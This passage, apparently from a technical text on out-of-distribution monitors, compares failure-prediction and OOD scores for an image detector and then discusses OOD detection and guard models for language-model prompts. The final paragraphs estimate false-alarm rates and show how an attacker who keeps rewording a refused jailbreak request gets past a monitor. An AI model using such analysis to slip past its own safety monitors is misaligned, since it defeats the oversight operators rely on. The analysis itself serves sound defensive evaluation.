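| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Six unfamiliar styles, average | Bad weather | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | 84.5% | 34.2% | 71.4% | 29.5% |
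| KNN | 65.1% | 32.8% | 68.3% | 32.7% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% | 67.3% | 34.1% |
| Gram | 65.4% | 29.8% | 67.8% | 26.0% |

Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. The three OOD scores hardly improved on this, which makes sense because the photographs were familiar. On the unfamiliar styles, failure prediction lost most of its advantage, and two of the OOD scores did better than it on sketches. Even with the best monitor, the detector missed about two thirds of the people in images in these styles.

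The gain on ordinary photographs also needs careful interpretation. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, so crowded images are more likely to be unsafe. A monitor that refuses crowded images will raise the gain, because people in refused images don't count. A missed person may matter most in those images, and the fallback has to handle them.

Predicting failures reduces unnecessary refusals when the developer has examples of the failures that matter, but it protects less against kinds of failure missing from those examples. For the landing system, a more accurate runway detector might help more than another monitor, since the network failed on a fifth of the images and all three monitors together caught only half of those failures.

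### Unfamiliar prompts to language models

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so developers have started to define unknown inputs as those that differ from a collection of acceptable text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) learn the distribution of safe prompts in an embedding space and flag prompts that deviate from it. They train their detector, T3, without harmful examples. They report leading results on 18 benchmarks for problems such as hate speech and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also report up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models.

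"Up to" refers to the most favourable comparison, so the typical reduction may be much smaller. Ganguly and colleagues also say that a detector trained only on safe English text works in more than 14 languages. If so, the embedding must place a harmless question in Hindi near harmless questions in English. The score must depend on unfamiliar content rather than unfamiliar form, which is also what accepting a snow-covered dog requires.

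Harmfulness and unfamiliarity are different properties. A request for help with a fraud may be written like any business email, while a harmless poem in an obscure dialect may resemble nothing in the detector's reference data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) lists unfamiliar but benign conversations as a drawback of adding OOD detection to a monitoring system. The study combines OOD detection with a guard model, a classifier that separates safe from unsafe conversations. The guard model was trained on 85,164 conversations, and the OOD detector is meant to help with kinds of failure that these did not cover.

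The benchmark sets its threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data. Its test set has 2,160 of these, so a threshold based on them depends on the 22 or so most unusual ones. By the formula of Bates and colleagues, the actual false alarm rate on such conversations could easily be anywhere from 0.65% to 1.35%. A service with a million safe conversations a day could therefore have anywhere from 6,500 to 13,500 false alarms a day, not counting those for harmless but unfamiliar conversations.

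Conformal thresholds can be applied to prompts with little change because they need only safe examples. An attacker's strange prompts don't affect the false-alarm rate for ordinary users, as long as the ordinary users' prompts stay similar to the calibration data. The thresholds have the same limits as they do with photographs, but misses are a bigger problem because an attacker can keep rewording a refused request. If the monitor misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 95% chance of getting through within 60 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.
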